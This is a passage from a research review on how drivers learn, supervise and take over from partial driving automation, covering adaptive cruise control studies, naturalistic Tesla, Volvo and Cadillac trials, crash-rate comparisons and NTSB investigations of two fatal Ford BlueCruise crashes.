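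### What drivers learn by using the system

Beggiato and Josef Krems provide the most direct driving evidence on whether use alone builds an accurate mental model. In a simulator experiment, they divided 51 people into three matched groups and gave each group a different description of the same adaptive cruise control. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks.

| Description | Knowledge after use | Trust and acceptance |
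|---|---|---|
| Correct, including the limits | The standard the other groups moved towards | Rose steadily |
| Idealised, with the limits left out | Moved towards the correct group's | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| Incorrect, with extra problems that never occurred | Moved towards the correct group's as the extra problems faded | Started lower, then rose |

Drivers' engagement in the side task reflected the same learning. Correctly informed drivers did less of the side task before situations in which the system might have trouble. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once. Those who had been told about non-existent problems were already less watchful on the second drive.

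So drivers can learn a system's limit by supervising it, and one encounter may be enough. That counts against a strong version of the mental-model account, in which people have to control a system to learn how it behaves. But everyone drove the same road each time, so some drivers may have remembered where the trouble was without learning what kind of situation caused it.

For the third group, forgetting was the right response, because their system did not have those problems. Forgetting was more worrying in the road study that Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues describe in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, because the limits drivers forgot were real and might have come up on the next trip. Fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove a car with the system over the same route ten times in two months.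 Learning, trust and acceptance all changed most at the beginning and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km. But limits that drivers had read about and never met tended to disappear from their mental models.

If, hypothetically, drivers met a particular limit once every 2,000 km on average, about 9% would meet it in the first 185 km. The rest would settle into a routine without having seen it.

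Drivers therefore learn about the events they meet while using the system and gradually forget the rest. In these studies, the main obstacle to learning seems to have been that drivers met too few failures, rather than that their role was passive. But neither study had a group that learned more actively, so they can't rule out that the passive role slowed learning. In the thesis, Beggiato recommends reminding drivers of the system's limits from time to time, perhaps on the car's display.

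### Six months with a new car

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Thirty-seven owners took a shorter version of the 37-question test six times in about six months and rated their confidence in their answers.

| Average score | Week 1 | Week 24 |
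|---|---|---|
| How the system works | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| The system's limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Overall | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% |

From the start, owners knew how the system worked, but they knew much less about its limits. Someone who guessed every true-or-false question on limits and left the pictures blank would score about 40% on average. Owners' scores on limits rose by eight points over six months of use, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the owners answered the same questions six times.

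Confidence grew faster than knowledge. Measured in standard deviations of the change across owners, confidence rose by about 0.75 and the overall score by only about 0.29. By the end, 12 of the 37 owners formed a group with an average score of 67% and average confidence of 90%, and they are probably the least likely to consult the manual.

Carney and colleagues also report that owners with strong final scores had improved over the six months, while those with weak final scores had got slightly worse. But they grouped the owners by final score, so anyone who happened to do well on the last test would tend both to land in a strong group and to show an improvement, which makes the finding less informative.

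Experiencing more failures might help owners learn faster. A fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, summarises a 2023 study by Anuj Pradhan and colleagues in which people drove a simulator four times, about a week apart, with five events in each drive. Those who faced rare situations beyond the limits of the driver-assistance system came to understand it better than those who faced only routine ones, according to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*. This fits Wickens's advice to expose people to a failure during training.

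### Whether knowledge speeds up the response

Gaspar and colleagues tested whether drivers who know more also respond sooner. They screened 231 people with four questions about adaptive cruise control and invited only those with high or low scores. The 39 people in the "strong" group then received a detailed explanation of the system and its limits. The 39 in the "weak" group learned little more than how to switch it on, set the speed and switch it off. Both groups then took a test, on which the strong group answered 92% of the questions about limits correctly and the weak group 47%.

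Each person then drove for about 40 minutes in a simulator. Three times, the system failed to respond to something ahead: a slow motorcycle, a work zone, and a car that had drifted towards the shoulder. Drivers with higher test scores switched the system off sooner in all three events. The correlations were −0.31 for the drifting car, −0.35 for the motorcycle and −0.36 for the work zone. A correlation of −0.35 means a driver one standard deviation above average on the test responded about a third of a standard deviation sooner than average. Test scores accounted for roughly 10% to 13% of the variation in response times.

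Even that probably overstates the link among ordinary drivers, because the researchers left out the 91 people with middling scores on the screening questions, and a correlation looks stronger in a sample of extremes. The groups also differed in experience. Eighteen of the strong group had driven a car with adaptive cruise control before, compared with three of the weak group, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

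Drivers in the weak group also came nearer to the obstacles, on average, than those in the strong group. They had five collisions and the strong group had three, but these numbers are too small to show a difference.

Knowledge seems to matter less when the hazard is obvious. Nearly everyone in both groups switched the system off for the work zone. The strong group was more likely to switch it off for the motorcycle, which a driver might reasonably expect the car to detect.

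In a fourth event, the system did detect a slow car and began to brake. Sixteen drivers in the weak group left the system on, compared with nine in the strong group, so the better-informed drivers also intervened more often when they did not strictly need to. Learning about the system's limits may have made them more cautious in general rather than better at predicting exactly when it would fail.

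After six months of ownership, 27 drivers from the study by Carney and colleagues faced the same events in the same simulator. Their test scores did not predict how quickly they responded to any of the three failures. This is weak evidence against a link, because a study of 27 people would detect a correlation of 0.35 only a little over 40% of the time. When the researchers combined these owners with the two earlier groups, the link reappeared in all three events, but the combined sample again included the extremes.

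The comparison between groups is easier to interpret. Owners responded to the drifting car about as quickly as the strong group did, but more slowly to the motorcycle. On this evidence, six months of ordinary use prepared drivers less well than a short, thorough explanation just before the test. The explanation was still fresh, though, and nobody retested the strong group six months later.

The earlier experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, with 26 participants, is also consistent with a link between knowledge and response. It found an effect of users' mental models but not of their trust. The Volvo drivers' trust ratings were associated with crashing, but those ratings concerned one specific situation, so they were closer to a test of the driver's mental model.

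### Practising on a computer

Most drivers receive little or no training in partial automation, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025). In *Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Roberts and Ebadi (2020) tested a PowerPoint training program cheap enough to offer widely. It follows a method with three stages, called mistakes, mentoring and mastery.

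The trainee sees each road scene as seven snapshots, each shown for two seconds, and clicks a button to switch off the automation if it seems necessary. A trainee who gets it wrong learns why and tries again, then has to show the same skill in a harder version. Seven of the 14 scenes involve a limit of the system, such as missing lane markings, a construction zone or an oversized lorry. In the other seven, the right answer is to leave the automation on.

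Roberts and Ebadi randomly assigned 36 drivers, with an average age of about 22, to one of three kinds of training. One group used the program, another read the relevant pages of an owner's manual and took a quiz on them, and the third learned about unrelated features such as parking sensors. Everyone then drove through ten simulated scenes, seven of which required the driver to take over.

| Training | Successful takeovers |
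|---|---|
| Computer program | 92% |
| Owner's manual | 27% |
| Unrelated features | 24% |

This is a very large effect, and nobody who had used the program took over in the three scenes that didn't require it. Practice with feedback was evidently much more effective than reading the manual, which barely helped even though the drivers had read the right pages minutes earlier and knew that a quiz was coming.

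It is less clear what the program did. The simulated scenes came from the same categories as the training scenes, so it may have taught drivers to recognise a particular set of pictures. In some simulated scenes, taking over was a precaution. In one, a building hid a pedestrian as the driver approached a green light. A driver who left the automation on there failed the test, but might still have braked on seeing the pedestrian. The trained drivers had also just learned which situations the researchers thought called for a takeover, while the other two groups had to work that out for themselves.

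The whole experiment took place in one session, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Beggiato's results give some reason to doubt that it will persist, because within two months his drivers forgot the system limits they hadn't encountered.

### A checklist for taking over

Another approach is to teach the takeover itself. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) at the University of Nottingham developed a routine called CHAT ("check, assess and takeover") for drivers of Level 3 cars. They taught it with animated slides and an expert's commentary, and wrote a conventional user manual as an alternative form of training.

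Drivers in the simulator did something else while the car drove, then received a notification to prepare to drive. The researchers counted mirror checks and recorded whether drivers noticed a car following too closely. These measures are useful because drivers in other simulator studies often resumed control without checking their mirrors. Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, which published the work, wrote that drivers who understand their new role and have a short checklist seem best placed to resume control.

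Shaw and colleagues had first interviewed ten experienced drivers and driving instructors. The interviewees agreed that people need to know more about automated cars, but they couldn't name any new skills that drivers would have to learn, such as using the checklist.

The checklist depends on having a warning, however. A driver with ten seconds can check the mirrors and assess the traffic before taking the wheel. In the motorway case, the driver has 2.1 seconds before hard braking must begin, and no signal to start the routine. A supervising driver could still use the "check" and "assess" steps continuously to stay ready, but that is a different habit from the one drivers learn from the checklist.

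### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

If passive supervision keeps drivers from learning a system's limits, teaching them those limits directly should help. Results from Gaspar and colleagues, and from Roberts and Ebadi, support this. Beggiato's simulator study also found little downside to honest descriptions, because drivers who knew about the problems in advance did not lose trust when they encountered them.

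Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez argue, by contrast, that drivers cannot learn every limit and should instead learn that they are responsible for intervening. The number of possible failures makes teaching the limits difficult. Stationary objects, just one of Roberts and Ebadi's categories, include stopped cars, fallen trees and construction zones. The limits also differ between cars and can change with a software update. A driver who follows a simple rule, such as braking whenever they would brake when driving manually, doesn't need to know why the system might fail.

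But drivers who accept responsibility may still expect the car to act and respond too late. The Volvo drivers' instructions covered both their responsibility and the system's limits, but many still crashed. The supervising drivers on simulated city streets also acted late, although they knew the system would not respond to hazards.

Either knowledge of particular limits or a general readiness to intervene could explain the results of both simulator trials. Gaspar and colleagues' well-informed drivers intervened more often even when the system was working adequately, and Roberts and Ebadi's trainees practised switching the automation off as well as learning when to do it. In a fairer comparison, researchers would train one group on a list of limits and another on responsibility, then test both a few months later on a failure that neither had heard of. The group trained on responsibility should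 do better if the benefit comes from a general readiness to intervene, but neither group should have an advantage if it comes from knowing particular limits.

On present evidence, how people learn seems to matter more than which of the two messages they hear. Practice with feedback worked much better than reading, at least for an hour or so. Hi-Drive (2025), a European research project on automated driving, has already drawn up a curriculum that combines theory with practice in simulators, on test tracks and on the road, and has run public courses at five locations.

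Airlines faced a similar choice when they automated the cockpit. At first they put the information in the manual, which grew from 342 pages for the Boeing 727-200 in 1970 to about 1,500 for a typical 757 in 1983. The crash rate stayed roughly level between 1983 and 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to about half of the fleet. Airlines also began teaching pilots a simplified model of how the automation behaves, how their attention drifts when a machine does the work, and how their job had changed. They renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" and taught monitoring as an active task. Pilots new to automated aircraft practised turning the automation off.

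The crash rate fell in the late 1990s and early 2000s as this training spread. The timing suggests that drivers, too, may need to learn about their own attention as well as the car, though it doesn't prove that the training was responsible. Drivers would be harder to reach than pilots. Airlines select their pilots, train them repeatedly and usually put two in the cockpit, whereas a driver can collect an unfamiliar hire car and be using its automation minutes later.

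## Observation of owners driving with partial automation

Simulator and test-track studies show how drivers respond to failures that researchers arrange. To see how people supervise automation on their ordinary commutes, researchers fit cars with cameras and record the drivers for weeks without intervening. Some drivers own the car and others borrow it for a month. The evidence on how well they supervise is mixed. Many drivers look away and let go of the wheel more when the automation is on, but in thousands of difficult moments on real roads, researchers found none in which a Tesla driver took over too late.

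### What an instrumented car records

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, used a typical set-up. Cameras in a Tesla Model 3 filmed the driver's face, the driver's seat, the central screen and the road ahead. Other equipment logged the car's position and the messages on its internal data network, which show whether Autopilot is on. Trained annotators went through the video frame by frame and noted where the driver looked, how many hands touched the wheel and what else the driver was doing.

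Sunglasses and darkness leave gaps in these records. Annotators could not code glances for about a third of the most common events in the study. The studies also measure attention and behaviour, but not mental models.

Dangerous failures are too rare to show up reliably in studies of this size. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, reports that automatic emergency braking activated about 31 times per million miles on North American highways in 2025 with its newest supervised system, and 119 times with people driving by hand. At the lower rate, Mueller and colleagues' drivers would have had about 0.4 activations in their 12,161 miles on Autopilot. Their cars ran older software, but even a rate ten times higher would produce only about four.

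The cameras mostly record routine takeovers, such as when a driver leaves the motorway or dislikes how the car is handling a merge. The driver chooses when to take over and usually has time to prepare, neither of which is true in a silent failure.

### Thousands of tricky situations and no late response

The best evidence that drivers supervise well comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. The drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. Annotators examined 18,928 times when Autopilot was switched off and found 8,729 "tricky situations", meaning challenging ones that could in theory have led to a crash. Several people judged each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time.

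They judged that the driver had done so in every case. Slashdot's *MIT Study*, which gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations, breaks down the responses:

| Driver's response | Share of tricky situations |
|---|---|
| Acted before the problem developed | 90.6% |
| Responded promptly once it had | 4.5% |
| Responded late or missed it | 0% |
| Other | 4.9% |

Fridman and colleagues call this "functional vigilance", which includes both noticing important signals and choosing sensibly when to drive and when to let the car do it. By that standard, a driver who glances at a phone on an empty road but takes over before roadworks is vigilant.

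The result matters because it comes from real drivers in real traffic. But the sample includes only occasions when Autopilot disengaged. If a driver missed a hazard and the car happened to avoid it, or the other vehicle moved away, Autopilot stayed on and the annotators never saw the episode. Excluding these episodes makes a score of zero much easier to achieve.

The 4.5% who responded promptly, about 390 cases, are the closest match to drivers facing an unexpected failure. With no late responses among 390 independent cases, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as about 0.8%. That is far below the 28% of supervising drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track, but the Tesla drivers weren't facing a hidden obstacle after half an hour of faultless automation.

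In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer objects mainly to the choice of drivers. The long-term participants were Tesla owners who had volunteered through flyers, online forums and word of mouth. Enthusiasts who know that a camera is watching may want to make the car look good. The short-term participants borrowed MIT's cars after a check of their driving records and more training than a buyer normally gets. Niedermeyer discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but that doesn't weaken the objection. Fridman and colleagues acknowledge that their owners were unusually tech-savvy and included no teenagers.

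They also suggest that Autopilot's flaws may have helped, because drivers learned its limits by repeatedly running into them. This is plausible, since the Tesla drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot. The Volvo drivers covered about 22 miles before the balloon car or garbage bag appeared, and the Tesla drivers would typically have dealt with one or two tricky situations in that distance. If Autopilot's flaws kept the Tesla drivers alert, their record is weak evidence of how they would supervise a better system.

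Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, cited the study as reassuring. But The Drive also quotes Musk as saying that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. Fridman's data contain no crashes, so they can't show whether that is true.

### What happens when drivers switch the system on and off

Drivers can be vigilant at difficult moments and still look away often in between. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 times drivers switched Autopilot off in non-urgent situations in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*. Glances away from the road were longer and more frequent with Autopilot on. Their statistical model reproduces this pattern, and other researchers can use it as a baseline for estimating how dangerous the inattention is.

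For *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), the same group studied 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after the owners switched Autopilot on, glances downwards and to the central screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Fatigue builds up too slowly to explain such an abrupt change; the owners seem to have treated Autopilot as permission to relax.

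*Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (American Press, 2021) describes a study, led by Pnina Gershon of MIT, in which drivers using Cadillac's hands-free Super Cruise kept taking control and handing it back. Gershon had expected them to turn the system on when it became available and off when they left the highway. A supervising driver may therefore be passive for only a few minutes at a time, unlike participants in experiments who must leave the automation on.

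Super Cruise starts some of the transfers of control back to the driver. Fourteen drivers who each had a Cadillac for a month experienced 265 of these transfers in 5,514 miles of automated driving, or about one every 21 miles. These cases show how drivers respond when the car hands back control, but not whether drivers would notice a failure by themselves.

Together, these studies describe drivers who relax when the road looks easy and step in when they see trouble coming. That works for a merge, a construction zone or a sharp bend. It protects them much less from a stopped car hidden behind a van, because the road looks easy until the van moves.

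### Four weeks in a Volvo

Drivers may become less attentive as they get used to partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has studied this change with MIT. In the first trial, ten people borrowed a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to hold the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the likelihood that drivers would handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel while using the system more than doubled over the month.

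In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed those ten drivers (group A) again, alongside two new groups. The 29 drivers covered 8,619.5 miles on limited-access roads, mostly driving manually. The table shows the percentage of time they spent on tasks that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the controls or eating.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
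|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Driving by hand, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

The odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 3.3 in group A and 4.4 in group B, though only the increase in group B was statistically significant. Drivers in these groups seem to have been careful with an unfamiliar system and then relaxed. Group C was heavily distracted from the start and hardly changed.

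The last row calls for caution because Group B's increase is based on a total of about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist across ten people. Roughly nine of those minutes involved a distracting task, so one long distraction could change the figure a lot. Group C supplied more than 80% of all the Pilot Assist driving, and it does not show the gradual decline that made the first trial well known.

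Hands-free driving was uncommon and also varied by group. With Pilot Assist, group A's hands-free driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time. Group B almost never let go of the wheel, and group C did so about 2% of the time.

The groups differed in their software and training as well as their drivers. Volvo changed the software between groups, first to make the steering assistance drop out less often and later to make the reminders harder to ignore. Group C's training emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Reagan and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these differences.

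NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* was larger and found less cause for concern. In it, 120 people borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks and drove 70,384 miles with both steering and speed control active. They did other things while driving, but no more with the automation than without it, and they were receptive to requests to intervene. The researchers concluded that the drivers' behaviour was consistent with active supervision.

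The Volvo data conflict with this less than they first appear to. Averaged over the month, group A spent about 11% of its Pilot Assist time and 14% of its manual driving time on distracting tasks. Group B's figures were about 11% and 12%. Only group C was clearly more distracted with the system on, at 32% against 17%. A comparison that pools four weeks can therefore miss a change over time, and its result can depend heavily on who the drivers are.

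### How drivers adapt to reminders

In Mueller and colleagues' study of Autopilot, fourteen people with no experience of partial automation each borrowed a Tesla for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked whether the driver's hands were on the steering wheel by sensing small turning forces. If it sensed none, a message appeared on the screen with a flashing blue light. If the driver still didn't respond, the car added one tone, then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

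The drivers received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. In 98% of cases they responded before the first tone. Over the month, first-stage reminders became more common and escalated ones became rarer:

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the car escalated its reminders. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time with no hands on the wheel around first-stage reminders rose by 33 percentage points. Glances off the road and activities unrelated to driving each rose by nine points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

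The number of reminders alone is a misleading measure of inattention. In about half of the first-stage cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor. The share of such reminders fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth, so later reminders more often went to drivers with no hand on the wheel. Reminders per mile rose by only about a quarter, which understates how much the drivers' behaviour had changed.

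The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the traffic because they appeared on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it. Some drivers satisfied the sensor by using a knee instead of their hands on the steering wheel. Investigators of a fatal crash in 2016 had already criticized how Autopilot monitored drivers.

Lockouts seem to have been more effective. There were 16, with nine in the first week and one in the last. Only four drivers had any, and one of them had 12, so the decline mostly reflects one person learning to avoid them. Two drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on two seconds after losing it.

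Like the cruise-control users in Beggiato's studies, these drivers learned about the situations they encountered. They understood the reminder system within weeks because it responded to them every few miles, but they had far fewer chances to learn how Autopilot would respond to a stopped lorry. Their learning also complicates a proposal from the Volvo track study, in which slow responses to reminders helped identify the drivers who later crashed. Drivers who know the routine can respond promptly to every reminder while paying less attention to the road.

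### Whether smoother systems make drivers less attentive

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets and junctions, but it is still a Level 2 system. As it improves, drivers have to intervene less often. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla FSD Works Well Most of the Time* reports that AMCI Testing, a vehicle evaluation company, had to intervene more than 75 times in an earlier test, or about once every 13 miles. AMCI's testing director was most concerned that the system could handle the same junction many times and then inexplicably fail.

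At that rate, a person who drives 600 miles a month with FSD would intervene about 46 times. At one intervention every 1,000 miles, more than half of such drivers would not intervene at all in a given month. Drivers would then have less practice at intervening and less reason to expect trouble.

After a new 1,000-mile evaluation, AMCI reported dramatic improvements in how FSD controls the car. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) adds that AMCI believes people become less vigilant when the system drives smoothly in good conditions, so they fail to intervene when it makes a sudden error. This fits the laboratory finding that people catch fewer failures when automation is more reliable. But it is the opinion of professional testers, who did not compare drivers' gaze before and after the improvement.

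Tesla argues instead that FSD leaves drivers more alert. Its strongest-looking evidence is that on North American highways in 2025, its driver monitoring detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. The difference could come from less effort at the wheel or from the times of day when people use FSD. Correspondence in NHTSA's files also raises the concern that Tesla may be encouraging drowsy drivers to switch FSD on. If drivers do this after a fatigue warning, the warning counts toward the manual-driving rate even though the tired driver continues with FSD.

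Tesla also reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD followed a driver-monitoring warning in the previous seven seconds. This sounds rarer than it is. The highway figure is 2.16%, and if warnings are equally common at other times, it corresponds to roughly one every five and a half minutes:

7 seconds ÷ 0.0216 ≈ 324 seconds

The Autopilot study showed that a warning doesn't prove the driver was inattentive, and drivers can also be inattentive without getting a warning.

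Tesla's gaze data are more direct, but all the drivers were its own engineering staff rather than ordinary owners. Across 28,307 lane changes in Europe, drivers checked a mirror, a side window or the screen before 92% of rightward changes with FSD and 81% of those they made manually. For leftward changes, the figures were 92% and 91%. These checks include glances at the screen that drivers may have made for other reasons. Tesla says that demonstration drives with untrained drivers gave consistent results.

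A proper test would follow the same owners as their system improves, and none of these studies does. The Volvo trial comes close by accident, because the first software update made the steering assistance drop out less often. If fewer interruptions quickly made drivers inattentive, groups B and C should both have been more distracted than group A from the start. Only group C clearly was, and it differed in other ways. The concern about longer gaps between interventions is reasonable, but field data have not yet confirmed it.

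### Why crash rates do not measure takeover ability

Tesla claims that cars with partial automation crash less, whereas one might expect them to crash more if supervising drivers recovered badly from failures. In its comparison, the rate of collisions severe enough to deploy airbags or similar restraints was 40% to 69% lower with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road.

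Road type alone can make FSD look safer than manual driving. About 63% of FSD miles in North America are on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in those Teslas. According to Tesla's figures for manual driving, emergency braking activates nearly three times as often per mile on small local roads as on highways. Even if FSD had no effect on safety, its mix of roads would give it about 15% fewer activations per mile than manual driving.

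Tesla compares FSD with manual driving separately for each type of road, but acknowledges that it doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers can take over before a hard stretch, as those in Fridman's study did nine times out of ten, and the harder miles then count as manual driving. Tesla assigns a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the previous five seconds, but not if the driver took over ten seconds earlier.

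Comparisons with the general population are even weaker. *Tesla Autopilot report shows improving safety record* notes that national figures cover cars of all ages and all kinds of drivers, and tend to count casualties rather than all crashes. Newer cars also have automatic emergency braking, which roughly halves rear-end crashes, according to Tesla's dossier. A car can therefore have a good record because of a feature that works whether or not the automation is steering.

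After the fatal 2016 crash, US regulators calculated from Tesla's data that its Autosteer feature had a large safety benefit. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* describes a later challenge to that calculation.

Insurance records don't depend on the manufacturer, but a claim usually doesn't show whether the automation was on. Comparing all claims for cars with and without the feature therefore dilutes any effect. If owners use it for 35% of their miles and it cuts crashes in those miles by 10%, their overall crash rate falls by only about 3.5%, assuming all miles are equally risky. Reagan and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 4% of registered US vehicles had both adaptive cruise control and lane centring in 2022. They consider it unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation than without it.

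Even perfectly matched crash rates would not isolate the driver's part. For crashes that follow a dangerous failure of the automation:

crashes per mile = dangerous failures per mile × share of failures from which the driver does not recover

Suppose one system fails dangerously every 1,000 miles and its drivers miss one failure in 1,000. A better system fails every 10,000 miles, but its drivers have relaxed and miss one in 100. Both systems have one crash from a missed failure per million miles, although the second group of drivers is ten times as likely to miss a given failure.

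## Investigations of crashes with partial automation engaged

Recordings from a crashed car sometimes help explain why that particular driver failed to take over, which crash rates can't do. The most detailed recent example is the NTSB's report on two fatal crashes in 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in hands-free mode. Each Ford hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph, and the recordings show no braking or evasive steering by either the driver or the car.

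### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10. His Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, above the 70 mph limit, when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication. That may be why he had stopped, but investigators couldn't establish the reason.

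The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. A camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Time before impact | Looking at | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 s | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6–3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2–1.6 s | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6–1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2–0.2 s | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2–0 s | Road | 0.2 s |

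The car had also alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

NTSB concluded that the Honda had been visible before the last moment. The crash resembles the motorway case with the van in that a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda, but the Chevrolet's driver estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed between her lane change and the crash. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed.

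Even an attentive driver would have had less than 12 seconds to react, because a distant car doesn't look stationary at first. At the looming threshold used earlier (0.003 radians per second), a driver would notice the closing motion about 140 metres away, 4.2 seconds before impact. To stop in time, a driver braking at 7 metres per second squared would have to start at least 2.4 seconds before impact. In the 1.8 seconds in between, the driver in this crash looked at the road once, for 0.4 seconds.

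### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through roadworks on Interstate 95 at about 72 mph, where the limit was 45. A broken-down Toyota stood in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out.

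Investigators estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the 0.08 level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood sample also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. Nobody documented when the hospital or police took that sample, so it is weak evidence of how much cannabis affected her.

The camera recorded the driver's eyes as on the road for all of the last five seconds before impact. But a still image from two seconds before impact shows a dark, straight-edged object, probably a phone, in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records rule out a call or text at that moment, but investigators never had access to the phone to check for other uses.

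Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles just ahead of her, lost control and hit the barriers. That car may have hidden the Elantra from her until very late. The NTSB couldn't tell whether it had, because the Ford's automation module kept only two seconds of data from before the crash, and by then the other car was already in the next lane.

Even on an empty road, a bend and a slight crest would have limited her clear view of the Elantra to about 160 metres. At 71 mph, she would have had 2.8 seconds before she had to brake hard, compared with 6.5 seconds at the 45 mph limit.

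The car had been in hands-free mode for only 86 seconds, so a gradual loss of vigilance during supervision is an unlikely explanation.

### The probable causes

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Why the driver did not respond | Distraction, probably by the navigation display | Alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone |
| What the distraction stemmed from | Overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving | Overreliance on the automation and misuse of it |
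| Contributing factors | The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda's position in the lane | Driving about 27 mph over the limit; a design that let BlueCruise run at that speed |

NTSB (2026) opened its news release with overreliance and did not mention alcohol, which makes the two crashes sound more alike than they were. The San Antonio driver showed no signs of intoxication, whereas the Philadelphia driver might not have responded even if she had been driving manually.

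### A design limit missing from the manual

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars, and braking for them could cause a rear-end crash. Both Fords were travelling faster than 65 mph, so their cruise control was working as designed when it did not slow for the stopped cars.

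Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without such a cut-off, but it needs strong agreement between camera and radar data before it acts. In Philadelphia, the sensors first identified the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale where braking requires five. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at night at such speeds.

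The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. It described emergency braking as working for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, with warnings about poor performance in some conditions, such as at night. A driver who had studied the manual could therefore have expected the car to brake. Drivers would seldom have learned otherwise from experience, because they rarely come upon a stopped car on an open motorway.

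This weakens NTSB's conclusion that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash. For the San Antonio crash, NTSB relies on the driver's nearly 12,000 miles in the car and his conversation with Ford, which show that he knew how to use BlueCruise but not that he knew about this limit. For the Philadelphia crash, investigators could not determine how much experience the driver had with the car, according to the same report.

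### How the monitoring missed both drivers

The driver monitoring system classified both drivers as attentive in the last five seconds. It used a camera on the steering column and issued an alert when the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat, looking away 96% of the time without ever getting an alert.

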